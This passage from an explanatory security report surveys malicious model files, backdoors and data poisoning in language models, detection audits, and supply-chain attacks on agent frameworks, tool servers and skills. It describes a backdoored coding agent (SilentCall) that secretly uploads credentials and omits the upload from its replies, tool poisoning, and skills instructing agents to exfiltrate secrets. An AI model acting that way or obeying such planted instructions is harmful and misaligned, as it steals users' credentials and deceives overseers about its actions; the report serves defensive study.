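The 79.8% loading rate depends heavily on the mix of models. Two YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 failures, mainly because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models from the other libraries, or 96%. A company that doesn't use YOLO could therefore expect far fewer failures. It might first have to edit some libraries' source code by hand, though, as the researchers did for five libraries before PickleBall could analyse them.

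The table compares seven tools on these 336 files. Ali and Case ran PickleScan, ModelAudit and ModelShield, and the other results come from Kellas and colleagues.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Benign files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 | 91 |
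| ModelTracer | Sandboxed loading | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Sandboxed loading | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

These results make the sandboxes look worse than they are. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most of those only printed text. Four were broken, nine needed Windows or missing packages, and one contained no malicious code, a labelling error that Qin and colleagues found independently. It is partly a matter of definition whether a file is malicious if it hijacks the loading process only to print text. A company would probably want to reject such a file anyway, which is a reason to use a sandbox alongside a scanner.

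The allowlists' perfect scores also call for some caution, because nearly all the malicious files came from earlier scans of Hugging Face and weren't designed to defeat these loaders. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested attacks designed to escape detection. In its July 2026 results, one class of attack evaded ten scanners 63% of the time on average and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Because the researchers built the attack to evade scanners, the 63% is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, since such an attacker can test a file against public scanners before uploading it. It does not estimate how much circulating malware the scanners miss.

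The same attack would not necessarily defeat PickleBall. But Kellas and colleagues left open whether someone could do harm using only permitted functions, and success against 84 known files can't settle that. If the insurer has to load a pickle file from a stranger, it should use a restricted loader on a machine with no valuable credentials, so that a loader failure would do much less damage.

### What a scanner's flag means

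A scanner often flags a file only because it contains a construct an attacker could use. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models and checked by hand the 565 files the scanners flagged. They confirmed eight as malicious, about one in 70.

The scanners' poor precision is only part of the reason. Malicious models are also so rare that even a very accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model to judge the purpose. On their own test set, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of benign ones. At that rate, 10,000 harmless files would still produce about 70 false alarms. If there were also eight malicious files, roughly nine flags in ten would be wrong. A security team would still need to check every flag, which is manageable at this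 number but may not be at 565.

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is the largest so far of where flagged models end up. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one open-source project, with a total of 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. People had also fine-tuned some of the flagged models into 419 derivatives, 43 of which were also flagged.

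Some of these references are surely harmless. The most common is to Hugging Face's own small test model, which developers mostly use in automated checks. The flagged model with the most derivatives is an official YOLO release, from the same family that triggers so many false alarms in scanners. The figures show how far a dangerous model could spread before anyone removed it, but not how many have spread.

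The way developers load these models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, and extracted the most common patterns of use. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Any "if" statement before loading was there for a practical reason, such as to see whether a copy was already on the disk. The method picks out frequent patterns, so it could miss the occasional careful project, and a company might check models before they reach the code. Even so, checking can't be common practice among these projects.

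The researchers also found 533 places where code loaded a model in a way that matched its flagged pickle weakness. In 272 of them, the programmer had used a function with no protective setting, and in the other 261 the setting had been left out or turned off. Recent versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader by default, so some of the code that leaves the setting out may be safe on an up-to-date machine.

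A model's name in a project doesn't prove that anyone ran the code, let alone that an attack took place. But the search missed names that programs assemble as they run, and it didn't cover private code like the insurer's, so the real number of references is probably higher.

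## Backdoors in training data and model weights

The insurer could load its claims classifier from a SafeTensors file that contains no code and still get a model with a backdoor that benefits a fraud ring. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which is ordinary malware, from poisoning, in which an attacker trains a hidden behaviour into the weights. A file scanner misses poisoning because it looks for code, and the weights are only numbers.

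### How a phrase becomes a trigger

An attacker who controls some of the training examples can pair the same unusual phrase, called the trigger, with the behaviour they want in each one. The model learns normal behaviour from the remaining examples. As training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds of example, the model learns to tell them apart by the trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test defences. They generally trained each model on the same request twice, once with the trigger and a harmful answer and once with no trigger and a proper answer, which ties the behaviour more tightly to the trigger. One of their attacks is close to what the fraud ring wants. They taught language models that label messages "safe" or "unsafe" to answer "safe" to a harmful message if it contained the word "pls". The strongest version worked at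 least 70% of the time in five of six base models, but 15% of the time in the sixth. Across all the attacks, average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models.

A trigger can also be a topic. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to misbehave in response to various phrases referring to Joe Biden. In one of these models, mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. Such leakage helps defenders, who may find an unintended trigger by chance.

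Attackers can tamper with the weights in several ways. An outsider can leave poisoned examples where a developer will collect them, such as on web pages or, in the insurer's case, in old claims. A publisher who trains the model controls all its data. An attacker can also edit a finished model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), output a short marker in response to a trigger. The edit took under six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, or a few thousand, which shows that an attacker may need to change very little. On eight reference prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same as before at every position checked, but eight prompts are too few to establish that the model is otherwise unchanged.

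### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If that were necessary, as researchers used to assume, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

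For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice that amount. Each model's training text had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Each of these documents consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

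The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200, while 100 documents were not enough for any. Adding clean data did not dilute the attack. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

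Anyone could write 250 web pages, but Anthropic argues that getting chosen pages into a developer's training set is harder, and that the result therefore helps defenders more than attackers. That seems right for outsiders, although a model's size is now less of a deterrent to an attacker who can reliably get pages into the training set.

The main result concerns a simple, low-stakes behaviour in fairly small models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This extends the finding to a more dangerous behaviour, but at a later stage of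 training.

Two papers from autumn 2026 address the open questions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed, so the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed is probably an approximation that holds over some range. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studied models that were later trained for command-line work, and found that backdoors from early training survived later training better in larger models. However, poison made up 0.1% of the data in those experiments, about 600 times its share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The paper is a reason to worry about large models, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt an agent.

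### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The insurer fine-tuned its downloaded model on its own claims. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens or deactivates a backdoor planted by the publisher. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier training stage.

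But Microsoft points to earlier work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. The experiments used different models, triggers and training methods, and nobody has a rule for predicting which backdoors will fade.

Cutting out parts of the model isn't dependable either. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another), the success rate of a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. A backdoor that made answers hostile was harder to remove. After the researchers cut 90% of the model, it fired more often than before, even though the model's knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing.

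### SilentCall

A backdoor in the insurer's coding agent could do more damage than one in the classifier, because the agent can run commands. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated such a backdoor. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a useful agent that behaves well until the date in its system prompt reaches 2026, then steals credentials.

The researchers used a language model to generate about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks, and made two copies of each. One copy had an earlier year and the normal tool calls, while the other had the year 2026 and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's replies were identical in both copies, so they never mentioned the upload. They then fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on these conversations.

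The resulting agents made the hidden call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. They nearly always made the legitimate call too, and at normal settings none of their replies mentioned the upload. But when the researchers gave the original model the same call and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. The agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data left it out. A programmer who reads only the agent's summary of its work would see no sign of the upload.

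Ordinary benchmarks would not help a buyer detect the poisoning either. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original, averaged over 18 benchmarks. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower than their original, but the researchers found that poisoned and clean fine-tuned models scored alike, so a buyer would probably attribute the drop to fine-tuning.

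To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their backdoors fired on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests.

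Clean examples instead kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 backdoored models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but not so many that it fires on ordinary requests often enough to be noticed.

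The threshold of 750 is specific to this model and payload. It does little to protect someone downloading an agent, since a malicious publisher can use as many examples as it likes. It matters more when an outsider has to slip examples into somebody else's data. If the insurer's classifier had a similar threshold, which no one has tested, the fraud ring would need to file hundreds of claims containing its phrase, and all of them would have to be labelled "routine".

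### Catching SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four methods of detection, and a defender's choice among them depends mostly on what the defender has access to.

One runtime monitor needs only an agent's tool calls, which anyone who runs the agent can see. A small classifier first sorts each proposed call into safe, warning or critical, in about 4 milliseconds. If the classifier rates a call critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught all of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, taking an average of 520 milliseconds per call. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

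For the insurer, 1.73% would mean about 17 interruptions per thousand legitimate calls. Some calls also took longer than the average time. About 43% of calls went to the language model, so each of those must have taken around 1.2 seconds.

The 100% figure calls for more caution because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command in a different conversation, so it shows only that the monitor consistently recognised one payload. The classifier had never seen this payload in training, which is somewhat encouraging, but uploading credentials is fairly blatant. An agent that quietly weakened a line of source code might be much harder to catch.

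Someone who has the weights can test an agent for a backdoor before using it by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At high temperatures, the backdoor sometimes fired without its trigger. At the highest setting, poisoned models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while clean fine-tuned models never made it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers found these calls by searching for a command they already knew. A real tester would have to recognise an unfamiliar command among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

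A model hub might have the resources for a more demanding audit, in which the auditor trains a clean model with the suspect model's own recipe and compares how far each has moved from the original. For each block of weights, the researchers computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and took the highest value for each model. The poisoned model's value was 2.2 times the clean model's at 4 billion parameters and about 1.5 times at 8 billion. The larger clean model had moved four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so no fixed threshold would work for both sizes and the audit needs a clean model for comparison. A dishonest publisher could misstate the recipe, and the researchers didn't test how much error the audit could tolerate.

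Benchmarks of safety and truthfulness failed to reveal the poisoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the poisoned and clean 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. Some of the backdoors made by Hughes and colleagues shifted scores on the same benchmark by up to 10%, but those backdoors changed the tone of the model's answers, whereas SilentCall adds an action and leaves the answers unchanged. An unusual TruthfulQA score may therefore be worth investigating, but a normal one is no evidence that an agent is clean.

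### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who could recover a backdoor's trigger could type it in and see how the model responds. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that tries to recover triggers. The Microsoft researchers had noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, often more exactly than their clean training data.

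The scanner first gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A poisoned model often responds by reproducing its poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects strings that recur in this text and scores them on three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the string largely apart from the rest of the prompt.
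- The output becomes much more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would normally produce.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on simple prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single punctuation mark from the trigger set off the backdoor.

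Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence, and it detected 36. In the five failures, the trigger either never appeared in the leaked text or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are strong results for a method that needs only the model's files, and it outperformed two earlier detectors on the same models. Still, 13 clean models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags as many as one in five clean models could plausibly have raised no false alarms on it.

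The last step also depends on knowing what kind of change to measure. For insecure code, the scanner used a code-analysis tool and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. A company worried about hidden tool calls would have to write its own measure. The scanner is designed for fixed trigger phrases, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several layers of defense.

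Backdoored models may not always memorise their poisoned training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. A model edited directly, as Tanveer did, might have no poisoned examples to leak.

Hughes and colleagues tried a more laborious search, adding about 24,000 candidate words one at a time to some 150 prompts. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But they had included the true trigger among the candidates, which a real tester couldn't do. The search also requires the tester to know which behaviour to look for, and in models that misbehave easily it is hard to tell a planted trigger from other words that have the same effect. In one poisoned classifier, 97% of random words changed the label, which makes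 it unfit to deploy whether or not the tester finds the trigger.

### Weight and activation audits in autumn 2026

Most of the newest methods compare a suspect model with one the auditor trusts. Some compare weights, and others compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. For eight models with backdoors, the top ten groups scored between about 0.3 and 0.8, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. The researchers had chosen a few of the groups for their closeness to the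 triggers, so an auditor whose prompts are less close to the trigger might learn less.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights at a given layer from the suspect's to get ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it computes σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, where x(k) is the token's usual representation at that layer, so σ(k) measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone is almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same base tend to change their responses to the same tokens. The method therefore computes z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) among clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token with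 the highest z(k) was part of the trigger.

Those models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion. An attacker who knows Khilar's formula can also train the model to evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

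*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that examine a model's weights, activations or outputs, using the same backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. A word describing the backdoor appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to spot it without knowing it in advance, in long lists of mostly irrelevant words.

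They also trained control models that had seen the trigger but had learned only normal answers. One of their trigger-finding weight methods ranked the phrase just as highly in a control as in a backdoored model. Such a method can show what a model learned to recognize, but someone still has to test whether the phrase causes harm. The researchers then tried two ways to evade detection. One hid backdoors from the activation and output methods, the other hid them from the weight methods, and no single method worked against both. Using both kinds of audit would at least make an attacker's work harder.

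| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | Found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Designed for fixed trigger phrases |
| Pallakonda and colleagues' weight audit | The base model and a clean model trained with the same recipe | Poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones | Relies on an honest recipe |
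| Haselhorst and colleagues | A trusted public model and ordinary prompts | Ranked prompts related to the backdoor far above chance | A person has to interpret the list |
| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | Fails against an attacker who knows the formula |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | Put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | One form of evasion hides the backdoor |
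| Tanveer | Nothing, though a base model helps | Labelled 4 of 5 poisoned models "backdoored" | Labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" |

Tanveer's scanner was better at flagging backdoored models than at clearing clean ones. It labeled no clean model "backdoored", so that label would be a good reason to investigate. But it labeled the fifth poisoned model and all the clean ones "suspicious", so it never cleared a model for use. Tanveer also used these models to develop the scanner, so it could perform worse on new ones.

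In a small study from May 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found a pattern in one model's activations that appeared only with the trigger, but it was counted as present in just 25% of triggered prompts. That was the highest possible score, because the test counted the pattern as present in only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, while 500 contained the trigger. A more important limitation is that Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the pattern, and an auditor wouldn't have any.

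Activations can also help detect backdoors after deployment. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the roughly 5% of an adapter's connection points that stay steady on clean inputs but spike when a trigger is present. It rejects any input that makes them spike. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes (simple classifiers that read activations) that detected imminent misbehaviour in experimental models almost perfectly. It warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known probe.

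The insurer's options depend on where the poison entered. If it came from the old claims, the insurer has the base model and knows its own training recipe, so it could compare the classifier with one trained only on claims it has checked by hand. If the publisher poisoned the base model, the insurer probably has no earlier version to compare it with. It would have to rely on tests that don't need a reference model, and Microsoft's test works only on models that generate text. Monitoring tool calls wouldn't help, because the classifier does harm by writing the wrong label. The insurer could still have people review a random sample of the claims marked "routine", which might expose the fraud even if no one finds the trigger.

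## Compromised packages, agent tools and credentials

An attacker can steal the insurer's credentials without tampering with its models. The customer assistant is mostly ordinary software, which the insurer's programmers assembled from packages. These are bundles of reusable code that strangers publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Packages depend on other packages, so installing one may bring in dozens. Their code can then access the keys that the assistant uses to reach the claims database, the email system and the model's provider. A malicious package can copy those keys while the assistant keeps answering customers.

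The insurer's build system is an even better target. Its servers fetch packages, test the insurer's code and put new versions into production. They need powerful credentials to do that, and they install packages with nobody watching.

### The agent-framework compromise

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. Its main Python package, `agent-framework`, has nearly 200,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two credential-stealing versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI.

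To do this the attacker needed the right to publish under Microsoft's name. Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), an analysis for the cloud security company Wiz, found that version 1.26.1 matched no release in the project's source repository and lacked a file that normally comes with one. The attacker had probably built the package elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI, so a reviewer reading the source code would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that the malicious code was only in the published packages. How the attacker got publishing rights is still unexplained. PyPI removed the first version after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attacker could still publish, and two minutes later uploaded the second version, which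 stayed up for about eight minutes.

Installing either version put a small `.pth` file in Python's packages folder. Packages can use these files to adjust where Python looks for modules, but Python reads them every time it starts and runs any line that begins with "import" as code. The malicious file therefore launched the credential stealer whenever any program in that environment started Python, even if nothing used Agent Framework. Applications kept working because the malicious versions still installed the genuine core of the framework. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays a warning from the security company JFrog that uninstalling the package with pip, Python's standard installer, starts Python and so runs the stealer again.

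The stealer searched environment variables, including those of up to 300 other running programs, for names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET and OPENAI. It also copied dozens of credential files, including those for Microsoft's Azure cloud, code repositories and Hugging Face.

Next, the stealer requested credentials that weren't stored anywhere. Cloud companies advise customers not to leave passwords on servers, and Azure offers a "managed identity" instead. A program on the server requests a token from a special address, and Azure issues one because the request comes from that server, so malicious code running there can request one too. The stealer requested tokens for 12 Azure resources, including Key Vault, where companies keep their other secrets. Version 1.26.2 also targeted GitHub Actions, a build service whose jobs can obtain an identity token and exchange it for access to Azure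 if the company has linked the two services.

In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder says that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing only stored passwords therefore doesn't address every credential. It is unclear how often the credential stealer's requests for tokens succeeded. The security company StepSecurity could confirm only that the code attempted them, and JFrog found that the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed and would have failed.

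There were probably few victims. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate. The stealer sent the data it collected to a free website that stores incoming web requests, and Read confirmed that the attacker's page captured at most 50 requests. One machine could have sent several of these, since the stealer ran each time Python started, and some may have come from researchers' test machines. But even one request could contain working keys to a company's cloud.

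### Stolen publishing rights

Earlier attacks in 2026 show how attackers steal publishing rights and what they do with them. LiteLLM is a gateway library that lets programmers call models from many providers through one interface. A company that uses it may keep its keys for all those providers in one place, and Yang and colleagues point out that malicious code in a gateway sits in the path of every request. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

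Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), a first-hand investigation, links the attack to a campaign by the group TeamPCP. The campaign had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run in their build systems, and then moved on to npm packages and another scanner, KICS. Scanners are a useful starting point for attackers because they already run where credentials are available.

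Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack an explainer for identity pros* puts the exposure between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day, and only for people who hadn't pinned an earlier version. LiteLLM had 96 million downloads the month before, from which Okta estimates that the malicious package was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The number of affected companies must be far lower, since build systems download the same package repeatedly. The attackers said they had taken more than 300 gigabytes of data but offered no evidence.

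A worm automates this kind of theft. When it reaches a developer's machine, it looks for a token that can publish packages, lists the packages the token's owner controls and releases infected versions of them. It may then steal another token from anyone who installs one of those versions.

A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread this way in May. SC Media reports that it compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads. The download count measures how popular the packages were, not how many people received malware. OpenAI, one of the victims, confirmed that the attackers had compromised two employees' devices and taken a limited amount of credential material.

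On 19 May an attacker also uploaded three malicious versions of `durabletask`, another Microsoft package, within 35 minutes. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found that the attacker had used a stolen PyPI token and never touched the source repository. The November attack looks similar, but Read found no link between the two.

The source repository was compromised on 5 June. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reports that an attacker used a previously compromised contributor's account to add malicious files to it. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* instead blames build secrets that Microsoft reportedly failed to replace after the May attack. Under either explanation, a credential the attackers already had still worked weeks later.

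GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories. TechRadar describes all 73 as compromised, but Kurmi describes malicious files in one, so the figure is more reliable as a count of repositories disabled than of repositories compromised. One of the disabled repositories held the official tool for deploying programs to an Azure service, and Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* reports that build systems around the world broke when the tool became unavailable.

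The June malware, Miasma, was a spin-off that appeared after TeamPCP released Mini Shai-Hulud's code. It also got into 32 Red Hat packages. By 7 June researchers were tracking 448 infected files on npm and PyPI, and the attackers were changing their delivery method every two or three days. None of the files had a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly known flaw, so a scanner that only checks packages against the CVE catalogue would have missed them. The 37 files on PyPI used the same `.pth` trick found in `agent-framework` five months later.

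### Why worms went after coding assistants

The files planted in Microsoft's repository in June were configuration files for programming tools, including the AI assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. They ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in one of these tools.

A project's configuration files tell a coding assistant how to work there, and some can specify commands to run automatically. Everyone who copies the repository gets these files. Programmers know that installing a package runs code, but they are less likely to expect that from opening a folder. Deleting a malicious package also doesn't remove a line that the malware has written into an assistant's settings. People who use these assistants tend to have access to source code, a cloud account and permission to publish, which a worm needs to spread.

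Attackers wanted to steal such files as well as plant them. On 8 October researchers found a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents and AI-written code in isolated environments. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware took configuration files for several AI development tools, along with npm and GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It could also try to spread through the victim's publishing account.

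Tensorlake's isolation did not protect its customers because the malicious code ran during installation, on the programmer's own machine or the build server, before any agent had started. If the insurer bought such a service to contain its coding agent, it would still have to treat the service's package as outside code.

The malware also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and if the owner revoked one, it could under some conditions wipe the user's home directory. Researchers caught the release about 11 minutes after publication, and the package averages only 12,000 downloads a week, so this attack probably did far less damage than the waves in May and June.

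### Tool servers and skills

A list of packages may leave out some suppliers of the insurer's agents, such as whoever runs a tool server. These operators matter because the model treats the server's tool descriptions as trusted context, as Yang and colleagues note. If the coding agent uses an outside server to look up postcodes, the server's operator could write a description telling the agent to include the customer's full claim file with every lookup. This attack, called tool poisoning, can work even if the server's code has no flaws. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different tool. In a rug pull, the operator replaces a harmless description with a hostile one after the tool has been approved. Tool servers also have ordinary software flaws, which an attacker can reach through the agent.

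Skills carry more of the same risk because the user wants the agent to follow them. In February 2026 Microsoft warned companies about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. It can download skills from outside and act on them with whatever credentials its owner has given it. Instead of writing a program to find and send those credentials, a thief may need only a few sentences of plain English that the agent obeys, and a scanner that looks for malicious code could miss them.

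The security company Zenity found a campaign of this kind on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had many downloads. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and send them out along with details of the machine.

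One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. One person may account for several installs, and some date from when the skills were harmless. Zenity couldn't say how many people lost credentials, so TechRadar's headline about "more victims than ever" goes further than the evidence. But the method is well established. Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be holding for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one has to delete it by hand.

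Registries do check skills. skills.sh's *agent-framework-azure-ai-py* (2026) shows that this Microsoft skill passed checks for malicious behaviour and hidden code by Socket, a security company. The audit dates from 28 April and covers only one version. Nothing suggests that this skill ever became malicious, but a pass doesn't show that the next update will be safe, and Zenity's attackers struck through an update.

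Finding hostile instructions in a skill takes some understanding of language, so Yang and colleagues use a language model to audit it. The model checks for poisoned instructions and for permissions that the skill's purpose doesn't justify. Because the model is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, they designed the auditor to treat everything in the skill as untrusted.

### The resale of AI access

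Some of the stolen keys give access to AI models. Such keys are sometimes called tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. A provider such as OpenAI bills each request to the account that the key belongs to, so a thief with the insurer's key can use the models at the insurer's expense.

Unit 42 calls this "token jacking". According to Business Standard's account of its findings, thieves resell the access, often at a steep discount, through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which forward buyers' requests to the provider with a stolen key. Unit 42 found companies that had lost millions of dollars before they noticed. It blames the generous limits that companies set to encourage experiments. A developer's account may have a high spending cap and permission to create more keys. A thief with that permission can create a new key that keeps working after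 the company cancels the stolen one.

Attackers can also use stolen AI access to commit further theft. Amazon's cloud division ran decoys that imitated model providers' services, and between 3 October and 5 November these captured requests from attackers' AI agents, including records of what the agents had been doing. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the largest campaign the agents used stolen AI keys to search for more credentials. Even a key with a low spending limit may therefore be useful to an attacker, who can use it until it stops working and then switch to another.

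### Controls, step by step

None of the insurer's own controls could have kept the attacker from publishing under Microsoft's name. They could have interrupted what came afterwards.

| Control | Step of the `agent-framework` case it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Installation of 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 | A programmer or update tool could still have changed the pin that evening |
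| Delayed updates | Installation, because PyPI removed both versions within an hour | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay |
| Internal mirror of approved versions | Installation | A mirror that copies new releases automatically could have kept the bad one |
| Disposable build machines | Repeated runs of the startup file in later jobs | Theft during the job that installed the package |
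| Rapid revocation | Use of the stolen keys | Whatever the attacker did before the keys stopped working |

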